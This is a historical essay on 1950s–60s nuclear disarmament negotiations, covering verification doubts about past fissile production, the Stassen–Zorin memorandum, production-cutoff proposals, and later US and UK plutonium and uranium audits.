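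Yugoslavia belonged to neither bloc. Its delegate, Mates, called the detection of nuclear stockpiles a "formidable" problem in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Eight Hundred and Seventh Meeting* (1955). He admitted he had not tried to understand the technical details and was relying on what the Subcommittee's members had said. His remarks are therefore better evidence of how the debate looked to an outsider than of the difficulties of plutonium accounting. He thought the change of approach also rested on "certain political considerations", and he did not want statesmen to blame scientists for it. He pointed out that none of the speakers who had stressed the difficulties had said comprehensive disarmament was impossible.

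### Noel-Baker's charge

Philip Noel-Baker, the Labour MP who had questioned Selwyn Lloyd about abolition in 1954, accepted that a government could hide bombs but still blamed the West for the failure of the talks. He made this case in the House of Commons in July 1957 (Hansard) and then in *The Arms Race* (1958), which Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, calls the classic account.

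Noel-Baker held the Soviet Union "overwhelmingly to blame" for the ten years up to May 1955, but said that "at the very moment the Russians became serious we ran away." After the Soviet Union accepted what he counted as seven Western points, the Subcommittee adjourned instead of drafting a treaty. When it met again, the West withdrew its own proposals.

Some people suspected this at the time. On 6 July 1955 another Labour MP, William Warbey, asked the government to deny press reports that it had revised its policy because agreement now looked possible (Hansard, 1955). The timing of the American change is less suspicious than it looks, because Washington had begun reviewing its disarmament policy before the Soviet plan appeared and was likely to change it whatever Moscow did in May. Noel-Baker also overstated the retreat, since Britain and France continued to support staged disarmament.

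On hidden bombs, he relied on press reports that experiments at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and elsewhere put the error in calculating past production at perhaps 10 per cent. If so, abolition would remove 90 per cent of even a dishonest government's stock. If the same percentage applied to the weapons of 1955, the Soviet Union could have hidden about 20 and the United States about 242.

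Noel-Baker proposed two precautions against the remaining 10 per cent. An international stock of nuclear weapons could deter or answer an attack by a state that cheated, and states could abolish bombers and guided missiles along with the bombs. He thought the remaining risk was smaller than the risk of keeping existing stocks indefinitely while more countries acquired their own. Both precautions had problems, because somebody would have to control the international stock and a civil aircraft can carry a bomb. But Noel-Baker did compare the two risks, which the American officials had not done when they asked for a guarantee.

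Lloyd, by then Foreign Secretary, replied partly with arguments unrelated to verification. He said that nuclear weapons were the reason Western Europe had survived in freedom, and that they made the Soviet Union's vast territory as vulnerable as a small island. A government that values nuclear weapons for these reasons has cause to keep them even if inspectors can find every one. But Lloyd also said he wanted comprehensive disarmament, provided that nuclear and conventional cuts went together.

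### Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock

Evangelista goes further than Noel-Baker. He thinks that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955, but that declassified American documents show the United States did not want one. In game theory terms, he argues that the game was Deadlock, not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In both games, each country chooses to disarm or keep arming. The table ranks the four possible results for the United States from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

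| Result | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| United States arms, Soviet Union disarms | 4 | 4 |
| Both disarm | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 3 |
| United States disarms, Soviet Union arms | 1 | 1 |

In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock, the United States does better by arming, whatever the Soviet Union does. Arming gives Washington its best result if Moscow disarms and avoids its worst if Moscow arms. The games differ only in how Washington ranks mutual disarmament and mutual arming. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it prefers mutual disarmament and fears only that Moscow will cheat. In Deadlock, it prefers mutual arming, so it would not want mutual disarmament even if inspectors could guarantee it. According to E-International Relations, a website on world politics, states are generally thought to have such preferences when they want to remain strong military powers.

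Better inspection therefore helps only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) showed that cooperation in that game becomes more likely when being exploited does less damage, and inspectors limit the damage by giving early warning of cheating. The same warning makes no difference to a government with Deadlock preferences, and one such government is enough to prevent a treaty.

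Defense Secretary Wilson's department told Eisenhower in a June 1955 memorandum that it would rather continue the arms competition than sign any of the agreements it thought likely. Reagan administration officials refused in 1982 to declassify much of the memorandum, and the government released the full text only in July 1989, after a request from Evangelista.

But sincere fear of cheating can produce the same refusal. Suppose the rankings in the table are actual values, and let *q* be the chance that Moscow signs a treaty and successfully keeps a dangerous stock of bombs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the treaty is then worth:

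3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q

This is more than 2, the value of continued arming, as long as *q* is below one-half. Suppose instead that being disarmed while the other country secretly keeps nuclear weapons would be a catastrophe, worth −100 rather than 1. The treaty's value becomes 3 − 103*q*, and the country should sign only if *q* is below about 1 per cent. At a 2 per cent risk, a government that sincerely preferred mutual disarmament would therefore refuse to sign, as would a government in Deadlock, which would refuse even if there were no risk.

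The American refusal to eliminate nuclear weapons therefore cannot show whether Washington's doubts about verification were genuine or a pretext. The ceilings on conventional forces proposed in the Subcommittee can help tell them apart, because cheating on those ceilings would have been easier to detect and less disastrous.

### The ceilings on conventional forces

The American reservation of September 1955 covered everything, including these troop ceilings, which did not depend on plutonium records. Inspectors who miss a hidden division one year can look again the next, because the government must still house, feed and train it, but an error in the recorded output of a reactor for 1949 stays in the accounts permanently. If accounting for old bomb material had been the only obstacle, Washington could have set aside the elimination of nuclear weapons and kept its offer to limit armies.

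Counting troops was not simple either. In his 1957 speech Noel-Baker complained that the Subcommittee had discussed manpower levels for five years without defining manpower. It had not decided whether to include civilians working for the armed forces or the Soviet Union's hundreds of thousands of armed security police, or how to limit trained reserves. But negotiators could have settled most of these questions by agreeing on definitions, without waiting for a way to find hidden plutonium.

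After the General Assembly's vote in December, Lodge asked in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations* that Stassen have authority to lift the reservation, "particularly with respect to reductions in conventional armaments". He also listed the prohibition and reduction of nuclear weapons and the order of disarmament. He called the reservation clumsy in debate and damaging in the cold war.

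The letter is weaker evidence for a pretext than this request suggests. Lodge thought the United States could "get the same results" without the reservation, so he wanted a better method, not necessarily a return to the old ceilings. He also advised accepting other countries' ideas when they were harmless and making a counter-proposal when a Soviet proposal would be embarrassing. Three months after the reservation, he complained that Stassen's latest study left unclear whether the United States supported prohibiting nuclear weapons even as an ultimate aim, so the government's own ambassador could not tell what its position was.

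The best defence of the reservation is that the Western offer was a package. NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies, and it had offered to give up those weapons only in return for cuts in those armies. Once officials concluded that they could not verify nuclear disarmament, they had good reason to reconsider the terms on conventional forces.

That defence explains a review of the ceilings better than it explains giving them up. If the United States was now going to keep its bombs, a common limit on armies should have become more attractive to it. Khrushchev later put Soviet forces in 1955 at about 5.8 million, and Evangelista says Western analysts generally accept Khrushchev's figures. The United States had about 2.9 million. Under a ceiling of 1.5 million, the Soviet Union would have discharged about 4.3 million troops and the United States about 1.4 million. Noel-Baker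 asked in 1957 whether such a deal would not have made NATO far stronger relative to the Soviet Union.

Moscow soon offered something close to it. On 27 March 1956 the Soviet Union proposed the conventional ceilings of the previous May without requiring either side to eliminate nuclear weapons. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, Gromyko explained that linking conventional and nuclear disarmament had been "a serious trouble on the way to agreement". The Western governments still rejected the plan's troop cuts, even though the uncertainty about old plutonium could not have been an objection to them.

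The British government gave Parliament a different reason, that the plan would drastically cut Allied forces and disrupt NATO while the disputes that had made the alliance necessary remained unresolved (Hansard, 1956). This was a serious objection. The plan would also have kept nuclear weapons out of Germany, and since the Geneva summit Moscow had wanted to limit the armies of smaller powers to between 150,000 and 200,000 men, while NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000.

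In March 1956 the West instead proposed higher ceilings of 2.5 million troops each for the United States and the Soviet Union, which would have required the Americans to discharge about one-seventh of their forces rather than nearly half. In July Gromyko appeared to accept this figure as a first step, provided that the lower ceilings followed. Lloyd admitted to the Commons in 1957 that on force levels the West "appeared to retreat". The difficulty of counting bomb material does not explain that retreat.

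### Stassen's dinner with Dulles

Stassen gave a more direct explanation in private. On 30 December 1955 he discussed disarmament alone with Secretary of State Dulles after dinner. According to Dulles's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Stassen said his group had become convinced that "any substantial disarmament would not really be in the interest of the United States". He said the best aim was to stabilise armaments at about their present level. Going lower would be dangerous because the Soviet Union could more quickly "reverse the field" and rearm.

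Noel-Baker asked why Washington would refuse to limit a Soviet army larger than its own, and Stassen's objection explains why. Even if both countries cut their forces to 1.5 million and inspectors counted every soldier correctly, the Soviet government could recall its trained men and march them into Germany, while American troops would have to cross an ocean. Better inspection would therefore not have overcome his objection.

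Dulles replied that if this was the American position, the government would have to think hard about how to present it. He thought the government would soon have to stop claiming to favour arms reductions while "using various excuses to avoid and postpone the issue". This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the pretext explanation, because the Secretary of State himself recorded it the next day in a top secret memorandum marked "personal and private", where he had no reason to try to impress the public.

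But Dulles did not say which excuses he had in mind, and the memorandum does not mention counting old bomb material. Stassen was also describing his own group's conclusion, not a decision by Eisenhower. Dulles's remark supports the view that officials were concealing their reluctance to disarm, but does not show that they disbelieved what they said about hidden weapons. Stassen had told the National Security Council in May that nobody could find all the hidden weapons, and he said nothing at dinner that contradicted this.

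The conversation weakens the argument that Washington held back on conventional reductions because it had to treat them as part of a nuclear package. Dulles asked about the resolution the General Assembly had passed two weeks earlier. Stassen explained that it did not require conventional reductions to wait for atomic ones, but he still did not want substantial cuts in either.

Dulles and Stassen were both planning that evening for a future with nuclear weapons. Dulles said that if the United States was to keep atomic weapons usable, it should put them more clearly at the service of the international community and let a wider group than the United States decide on their use. Stassen liked the idea and suggested providing some weapons to regional alliances.

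### Would Moscow have admitted the inspectors?

The Soviet government was also telling the truth when it admitted in May 1955 that inspectors could not stop the secret manufacture of nuclear weapons. Its sincerity can likewise be tested by whether it accepted inspection of conventional forces. Barracks, depots and arms factories are easier to inspect than a hidden store of plutonium, and the Soviet plan to cut armies by millions of men implied that inspectors would have to visit them.

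Harold Macmillan, then Foreign Secretary, told the Commons on 30 November 1955 that Moscow had "never accepted control" and had never made a straightforward proposal for it. In the same exchange (Hansard, 1955), Warbey objected that the May plan had gone a long way towards the Western position on inspection and asked what gap remained. Macmillan referred him to the discussions at Geneva.

In its plan of March 1956, Moscow offered inspectors unlimited access to military units, bases, stores of equipment and ammunition, and factories making conventional arms, but did not list nuclear plants. The inspectors would be in place a month before the first reductions began. These terms were close to what Nutting had asked for the previous December.

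In November 1956 Moscow also accepted aerial photography for the first time, in a zone reaching 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. It did not say when the flights might begin. Measured from the border between the two Germanys, the zone would have ended near the Soviet frontier, so the flights would have photographed Moscow's allies far more than the Soviet Union itself.

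The West did not find out whether Moscow would keep these promises. Bloomfield and colleagues, writing in 1965 without access to Soviet archives, concluded that Western governments never explored the possibilities or ambiguities of the May plan. They could not rule out that the plan was purely a tactic. They also thought that some Soviet leaders, though not all, might have argued successfully that Moscow would lose nothing and gain much if the West accepted it.

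The Soviet records released since then add only a little. Khrushchev privately told the Central Committee on 12 July 1955 that the May proposals gave Moscow "the possibility of taking the initiative". He was describing a diplomatic advantage, but he may also have wanted an agreement.

The Soviet Union announced unilateral troop cuts of 640,000 in August 1955 and 1.2 million in May 1956. In December 1959 Khrushchev (1959) proposed to the party's Presidium that the country cut another 1 to 1.5 million, even if no other country did the same. He argued that missiles and nuclear weapons made a large army unnecessary, and that Soviet prestige "would grow enormously" (Wilson Center Digital Archive). The Soviet government probably meant what it said about force levels, since it was willing to cut its army for nothing in return. But unilateral cuts require no foreign inspectors, so they don't show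 that it would have admitted any.

In Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from his memoirs, the Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, who later defected, recalled asking Gromyko how to explain a policy reversal on a later disarmament decision. Gromyko told him that no explanation was necessary because the decision would have "tremendous political effect", which was the main objective. Critics have questioned the memoirs' account of his defection, though Evangelista notes that nobody has challenged the details of his early years in the Foreign Ministry. In July 1961 Khrushchev was still calling for reductions in stages with verification to match, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). That position allowed inspectors to check each cut but did not give them access to the whole country beforehand.

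British officials at the time thought the new Soviet policy was more than propaganda. Swann's thesis *British Attitudes towards the Soviet Union, 1951-1956* (1994) finds that by 1956 they attributed it to several causes, including West German rearmament, the cost of Soviet defence and of supporting allies, and above all the development of hydrogen bombs. After the Geneva summit Macmillan was convinced that "there ain't gonna be no war". By the end of 1955 the Foreign Office had concluded that Moscow still wanted global supremacy but meant to pursue it through trade and aid.

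If London was right, Soviet leaders had a real interest in reducing the danger of war. But they could do that by lowering tension and cutting their own army, without opening their country to foreigners. There is therefore much better evidence that they were willing to cut troops than that they were willing to accept inspection. Western officials had some reason to doubt Soviet willingness on inspection while ignoring it on troop cuts.

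### A true doubt that was also welcome

Evangelista criticises theories of negotiation that treat each country as a single player with one set of preferences. One example is Tit-for-Tat, in which a country cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. This can work only if somebody on the other side wants to cooperate and has the power to do so. In Washington in 1955, officials differed on both counts.

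Eisenhower had said in February that he would accept abolition under a foolproof system. By his own account he was in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and doubt about hidden weapons stopped him. Wilson's department was in something closer to Deadlock. The State Department wanted to keep elimination as a distant hope, mainly for diplomatic reasons, and Stassen wanted a freeze. These officials disagreed about nearly everything else in disarmament policy, but they could all accept that inspectors would not find every bomb.

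That agreement may explain why nobody pressed for an estimate of how much the inspectors would miss, since only an official who wanted abolition had any use for one. In August the government appointed Ernest Lawrence's group to study nuclear inspection, which is some evidence that its doubts were genuine. But Stassen had already recommended that the United States stop proposing elimination, and his recommendation did not depend on what the group might find.

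The mixed explanation fits these documents best. Officials sincerely doubted that old bomb material could be accounted for, and this was the main reason Eisenhower gave up on abolition. The doubt was also convenient for officials who had never wanted abolition, and the reservation extended its effect to conventional forces, where officials had other reasons for refusing an agreement. If Lawrence's group had found a reliable way to count old bomb material, Eisenhower would have had to choose between his February offer and his Defense Department's advice, and the argument over the size of armies would have continued much as before.

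## Stopping future production and leaving old stocks uncounted, 1956–1957

When American officials agreed in January 1955 that nobody could account for all past production of fissile material, Robert Bowie of the State Department suggested starting with an inspected halt in new production. Within two years, an agreement to stop producing fissile material for weapons, known as a production cutoff, had become the main nuclear proposal of the United States. Eisenhower later said that it was not "technically feasible to ban the bomb now", so his government had urged the cutoff as a first step (quoted in Burr 2010, *We can't go on the way we are*, a collection of declassified documents on the cutoff).

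### Why inspectors can check a cutoff

To verify elimination, inspectors have to account for all the fissile material a country has ever made. Under a cutoff, they start with an inventory of zero on the day it takes effect and measure only what the plants make from then on. They can recalibrate an instrument that reads low and measure the material again if two results disagree.

Suppose a country has made 20,000 kg of plutonium for weapons and, after a cutoff, goes on making 2,000 kg a year for civil use. A 5 per cent uncertainty in the old total is 1,000 kg, enough for 200 bombs at 5 kg each. If inspectors can measure the new output to within 1 per cent, the country could divert about 20 kg a year undetected, enough for four bombs. At that rate, diverting 1,000 kg would take 50 years. The cutoff leaves the old 1,000 kg in doubt, but the country has much less reason to hide any of its old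 plutonium because it may legally keep all of it.

The 1 per cent figure is realistic for the period. In January 1960 a government study led by Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer, concluded that inspectors would have a poor chance of detecting diversions below 1 per cent of annual production and a good chance of detecting larger ones. Inspectors would need a staff of nearly 370 to establish a reasonable suspicion of a 0.5 per cent diversion at a single plant, such as the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. The study cited an estimate that a worldwide system would need 13,000 people by 1968.

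The United States did not publish a specific inspection plan until June 1964. As Burr describes it, inspectors would stay outside the enrichment plants and measure the electricity and uranium going in and the declared product coming out. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kg of uranium-235, all of which must leave in the product or the waste, and the electricity supply limits how much the plant can enrich. The International Atomic Energy Agency or a similar body would inspect reactors regularly. Inspectors would have complete access to the plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, where the plutonium first becomes usable in a bomb.

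### What a cutoff leaves open

A government could build a secret plant. Coolidge's study warned that centrifuges, then a new way of enriching uranium, would be easier to conceal than the huge diffusion plants. A panel under James Perkins, the president of Cornell University, concluded in 1961 that 350 inspectors in the Soviet Union would probably detect illicit diversions of at least 2 per cent of the 1963 Soviet stockpile a year. That standard was not strict, because a country that stayed just below it for ten years would add almost a fifth to its stock.

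Uncounted old stocks would also make cheating harder to prove. Inspectors who found plutonium in an undeclared store would have to show that the country had made it after the cutoff, since earlier material would be legal.

Even with perfect inspection, a cutoff preserves the lead of whichever country has produced more. In 1956 that was the United States.

### Eisenhower's decision in 1956

On 26 January 1956, Stassen proposed to the National Security Council that if Moscow accepted Open Skies and inspection of its nuclear plants from the outside, the United States would agree, perhaps two years later, to use all new nuclear material for peaceful purposes. He also listed what the United States would refuse, beginning with the elimination of existing nuclear weapons. Dulles accepted that nobody could verify how many weapons the Soviet Union had hidden, and wanted to control bombers and missiles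 instead. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he also thought that disarmament proposals were "probably an operation in public relations".

Eisenhower made the offer to Bulganin in a letter on 1 March 1956. According to a chronology in an archive run by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, he said the United States would work out safeguarded arrangements to stop new fissile material anywhere in the world from adding to weapons stocks. For existing material, he referred to his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, in which he had proposed that governments contribute some of their nuclear material to an international agency. He did not ask either country to declare how much it had.

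Stassen brought a more detailed plan to the White House on 11 September. All production would come under inspection after 1 July 1957, and none of it would go into weapons. The nuclear powers would then transfer material from earlier production to supervised peaceful use "in successive increments". Weapons stocks would shrink, but each nuclear power would keep a "very substantial" capability for the "foreseeable and conceivable future".

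Strauss, of the Atomic Energy Commission, said the United States had to keep stockpiling for at least two more years, because it was now making in a month what it used to make in a year. Admiral Radford, for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that reliable inspection would ever be practical. He also said the country was short of defensive nuclear weapons and the military would have to revise all its war plans if stockpiling stopped in the next two years.

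Eisenhower answered that "some other way must be found", according to the Eisenhower Library's *Summary of Conference at White House* (1956). He worried about the cost of the arms race and about nuclear weapons spreading to many countries that would be very hard to stop once they had decided to build them. He also ruled that Soviet acceptance of Open Skies was not a condition for other agreements. But when Radford complained of uncertainty, Eisenhower told him to plan as if there would be no agreement.

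Officials still had not decided what to do about the old stocks. In a draft position paper that December, the diplomat Edmund Gullion argued that a cutoff would stop Soviet production before it reached a "dangerous peak". He left open whether states would have to disclose their past production or let inspectors verify it.

The US memorandum to the United Nations of 12 January 1957 went further on this point than the earlier proposals. In Burr's summary, once new production was under control, existing stocks could be reduced and past production ascertained to determine the size of the transfers. Because the hardest accounting problem, measuring past production, came after the cutoff, production could stop even if nobody ever solved it.

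### Stassen's memorandum to Zorin

The Subcommittee held its longest session in London in the spring and summer of 1957. A British delegate later told the General Assembly that all five governments had agreed to concentrate on partial disarmament, according to a United Nations record. In May Stassen reported to Washington that the Soviet delegates had dropped much of their propaganda and were talking plainly. They were very worried that an international agency might take over their nuclear industry, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957).

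Eisenhower approved new negotiating terms on 25 May. Six days later Stassen read an informal memorandum to Valerian Zorin, the Soviet delegate, and gave him a copy. It differed in several places from the approved terms, which appear in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee* (1957).

| | Approved terms | Stassen's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection system ready | July 1959 or later | 1 March 1959 |
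| Cutoff | One month after that | One month after that, or as soon as possible |
| Transfers from old stocks, US to Soviet share | 55 to 45, unless Moscow insists on 50 to 50 | 50 to 50, or 53 to 47 if Moscow prefers |
| British transfers | Added to the American and Soviet total | Subtracted from the total before the two split the rest |
| Halt to nuclear tests | 12 months, after which the US intends to resume | 10 months, after which a control board could extend it |

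Stassen told Zorin that a "comparatively simple inspection system" at the plants and the new stockpiles would be accurate enough, and would not amount to managing either country's nuclear industry. He gave the example of the two countries transferring 200 kg of fissile material in 1960. At a ratio of 53 to 47, the United States would provide 106 kg and the Soviet Union 94 kg. The memorandum did not mention the approved condition that the transfers would be limited and leave each country with a very substantial nuclear force.

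Stassen argued for nearly equal transfers by citing a Soviet claim of February 1955 that the USSR matched or led the United States in producing hydrogen weapons. Moscow could hardly ask for a more favourable split without admitting that the claim was false.

He also explained, when discussing conventional arms, why he preferred fixed quantities to percentages. Moscow had proposed a 15 per cent cut, and he answered that nobody could say what 15 per cent represented without knowing the total. The same problem applies to plutonium. Inspectors can weigh 94 kg when a country hands it over, but they can't check that it is a tenth of the country's stock unless they know the size of that stock.

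### The allies' complaints

Stassen had consulted the British, French and Canadians on the outline of the new American position, but not on giving Zorin a memorandum. The French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, sent a "strong objection". Harold Macmillan, who had become Prime Minister in January, complained to Eisenhower that Stassen had briefed NATO three days earlier without saying what he was about to do. On 4 June Dulles told Stassen that the memorandum "exceeded your authority both as to substance and procedure" (Dulles, 1957, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

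Two days earlier, Stassen (1957) had defended himself in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, arguing that a written text was needed to prevent misunderstandings in translation. He added that if Moscow used the text only for propaganda, that would be a "cheap and quick way" of finding out that it did not want a serious agreement.

Macmillan objected to the policy as well as the procedure. Britain had started producing fissile material years after the United States and the Soviet Union, and had begun testing hydrogen bombs only that May. According to the State Department, he wrote that a cynical critic might say the plan would leave "two great nuclear powers" and prevent Britain from developing the strength it was beginning to acquire. The approved American terms tried to address this with a "saving clause", under which states might have to transfer only material above a certain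 minimum. The clause would have let Britain keep the material it had but would not have let it catch up with the other two countries.

Eisenhower wrote to Macmillan on 26 June that he fully understood the concern. He reaffirmed an agreement Stassen had reached in an exchange of letters with Allan Noble, a British minister, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1957).

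France had no nuclear weapons yet, and the American terms would have required it never to make any. Stassen had told the Council in May that the French would start building a weapon within two months if the three nuclear powers did not reach an agreement.

### The August package

Eisenhower's terms in May required each country to transfer to peaceful use any fissile material not yet inside weapons. In June Washington revised its position to let each country use the material it had on hand at the cutoff to finish weapons already in production, according to the Office of the Historian's *Department of State Position Paper*. The revision also restored the 55 to 45 split and the July 1959 date.

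The Soviet government attacked this part of the plan on 27 August, two days before the West presented its full proposals. In a statement that Zorin read to the Subcommittee, recorded in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957), it complained that states would keep their weapons and go on making more from existing stocks of fissile material. It asked what purpose a cutoff would serve if the United States kept making bombs "just as before". It concluded that a cutoff would matter only together with a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of all stockpiles.

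The Soviet government was right that a cutoff would not immediately stop either side from adding bombs, but "just as before" was an exaggeration, because a country with no new material would eventually run out. The Soviet alternative had a worse problem. It made the cutoff wait until all stockpiles were destroyed, and both governments had said in 1955 that inspectors could not guarantee this.

On 29 August the four Western governments presented a package of partial measures that included troop reductions, a temporary halt to nuclear tests and a production cutoff one month after inspectors were in place. Agreed transfers from old stocks would follow, with no requirement to verify the size of those stocks. The governments made the provisions "inseparable", so Moscow could not accept the test halt it wanted and reject the cutoff.

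The Soviet Union rejected the package and again called for an absolute ban on nuclear weapons. The Subcommittee submitted its last report on 6 September and never met again. According to Hansard (1957), Britain and 23 other governments then sponsored a General Assembly resolution supporting the Western proposals. The Assembly adopted it in November, but according to Lay, Western-aligned countries as well as the Soviet bloc criticised the inseparability condition.

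Even Stassen soon wanted to postpone the cutoff. After the talks, he told the National Security Council that the cutoff would require a "most long-drawn-out, detailed, and comprehensive inspection system", according to a record in the ICAAD archive. He had told Zorin that a comparatively simple system would do. Both statements can be partly right, but he had described to Zorin only the fairly simple task of watching known plants, not the harder one of searching a continent for unknown plants.

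### How equal transfers widen a lead

Suppose the United States has 30,000 kg of fissile material and the Soviet Union has 10,000 kg, a ratio of three to one. If both produce another 3,000 kg a year, after ten years they have 60,000 kg and 40,000 kg, and the ratio has fallen to 1.5 to one. A production cutoff at the start would keep the ratio at three to one.

Now suppose each country transfers 2,000 kg a year to peaceful use. After one year they have 28,000 kg and 8,000 kg, a ratio of 3.5 to one. After three years it is six to one, and after five the Soviet Union has nothing left while the United States still has 20,000 kg. If the stocks start at *A* and *B*, and each country has given up *t*, the ratio is:

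(A − t)/(B − t)

When *A* is larger than *B*, this ratio grows with every transfer. It stays constant only if the two countries transfer material in proportion to their stocks. The next table shows what remains after they transfer a combined 20,000 kg, under the splits Washington considered and under a proportional split.

| US to Soviet share of transfers | US stock left | Soviet stock left | Ratio |
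|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 20,000 kg | 0 | – |
| 53 to 47 | 19,400 kg | 600 kg | 32 to 1 |
| 55 to 45 | 19,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 19 to 1 |
| 60 to 40 | 18,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 9 to 1 |
| 75 to 25 (proportional) | 15,000 kg | 5,000 kg | 3 to 1 |

In practice the transfers would have stopped much earlier, because the American terms left each side a substantial force. But each transfer would have weakened the Soviet Union's relative position, even at the 60-to-40 ratio Washington had adopted by 1969. An American position paper of March 1962 estimated that equal transfers would exhaust the Soviet stockpile before the American one, and suggested proportional transfers as a fallback if Moscow objected.

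Proportional transfers would have been fairer, but the two sides would first have had to agree on the size of each stock, which was the accounting problem the cutoff was meant to avoid. An error would have done less harm, however, because it would have distorted the shares without leaving one side disarmed.

The three-to-one ratio in the example is close to what American officials expected. Secretary of State Christian Herter told the National Security Council in 1960 that the United States was ahead by ten to one, and the Joint Chiefs estimated in 1961 that a cutoff in mid-1963 would leave it with three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, asked in 1964 why Moscow should accept a cutoff when the Americans had been producing five years longer. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, replied that the United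 States had offered to transfer more than it asked of the Soviet Union. In the example, the United States would have had to transfer three times as much as the Soviet Union to keep the ratio from rising.

A cutoff appealed to Washington partly because it would preserve the American lead. Eisenhower and his advisers agreed in September 1956 that it would leave the country with a "very substantial nuclear capability". By 1960 Eisenhower also argued that verification would give the United States "broad access all through the Soviet Union", so Moscow would have lost secrecy as well as the chance to catch up.

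### Changing interests, 1958–1969

In April 1958 British officials rejected the cutoff, telling the State Department that even a temporary shutdown of nuclear plants "could spell economic ruin" because the country badly needed the electricity. A month later they said they could accept it if there was proper verification and the United States supplied enough material to complete the British weapons programme, so their main concern had evidently been bombs. An Anglo-American agreement that July opened the way to exchanges of weapons designs and material, but in 1964 Britain still said it could not support a cutoff.

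American support also depended on the lead. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs judged that a cutoff "would not be disadvantageous", provided it was effectively verified and exempted the tritium needed to maintain existing weapons. By the late 1960s Soviet production was catching up, and the Chiefs said they could not rule out a significant disadvantage. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that American interest had declined because the ratio between the two stockpiles was "diminishing rapidly". When the National Security Council discussed the proposal in March 1969, President Nixon decided to "let it rest there".

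### Moratoria without a treaty

The largest producers eventually stopped on their own. The United States stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in 1988, and President George H. W. Bush announced in July 1992 that it would make no more of either for weapons. Britain, France and Russia announced similar halts during the 1990s. China appears to have stopped too, but has never formally committed to a halt. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had far more material than they needed, so they gave up little by stopping. No common inspection system covers these moratoria, and any of the governments could resume production without breaking a treaty.

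In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus, agreed to set up a committee to negotiate a verified fissile material cutoff treaty. The mandate left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. In 2006 the United States submitted a draft with no verification provisions. Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009, for much the same reason as the Soviet Union in the 1960s. It fears that a cutoff would preserve India's advantage in fissile material, and wants the treaty to deal with existing stocks.

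By 2025, thirty years after agreeing on the mandate, the Conference had not begun negotiations. Two groups of government experts met under the United Nations between 2014 and 2018 and set out the options, but did not settle the dispute over stocks. India, Pakistan and North Korea were still producing material for weapons.

The main nuclear powers have preferred a treaty that covers only future production, while many states without nuclear weapons want it to reduce or at least control existing stocks. Burr describes a compromise proposed in 2008 by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. States would declare and place under safeguards their civilian stocks, material released from military use, and enriched uranium kept for purposes such as submarine fuel. Without such a rule, a country could stop making plutonium for weapons and then build new bombs from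 its civilian plutonium. The compromise would not require states to declare the material in their weapons, so it would not satisfy Pakistan's demand.

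## Can past production be reconstructed later?

In May 1955 Stassen assumed that nobody could ever verify total nuclear disarmament. By December, Lodge accepted that technical developments might change this. Since then two governments have audited their own production of fissile material, and physicists have found ways to estimate a plant's output from traces left inside it.

### Governments that audited themselves

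The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium*, published in 1996, declassified the last part of the American plutonium inventory, including the material in weapons. The 2.8 tonnes missing from the report's balance would be enough for about 470 bombs at 6 kg each.

Workers later recovered 0.4 tonnes of that plutonium while closing the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and cleaning up the Hanford production site in Washington State, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012). Of the 2.4 tonnes still missing, the Department attributes 0.8 tonnes to waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. It has more than quadrupled its estimate of the plutonium in Rocky Flats waste from before 1970. This supports the view that most of the gap came from poor measurement, although the new waste figure is also an estimate.

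The enriched uranium audit took longer to appear. According to a letter from the U.S. Department of Energy (2006) to the Federation of American Scientists, the Department finished the audit in January 2001, refused in January 2005 to release any of it, and lost part of an appeal that March. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2005) puts American production at 1,045.4 tonnes, containing 859.2 tonnes of uranium-235, of which 3.2 tonnes are unaccounted for.

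That gap is small partly because surpluses at some sites cancel losses at others. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee was short by 1,017 kg of uranium-235, while the Savannah River site in South Carolina had a surplus of 422 kg. The figure also leaves out the gaps inside the enrichment plants, where nobody could separate the highly enriched uranium from the rest. The Department later corrected the production total of 994 tonnes it had announced in 1994 by 51 tonnes, far more than the gap. Outsiders can't check the arithmetic because the Department blacked out several lines of the balance, including transfers to foreign countries.

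In 2000 the UK Government published *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, an audit of plutonium at the site that makes the cores of British warheads. Records show that 16.83 tonnes arrived and 13.61 tonnes left, so 3.22 tonnes should have remained. The site held 3.51 tonnes. The surplus of 0.29 tonnes is 9 per cent of the expected stock, but only 1.7 per cent of all the plutonium Aldermaston received.

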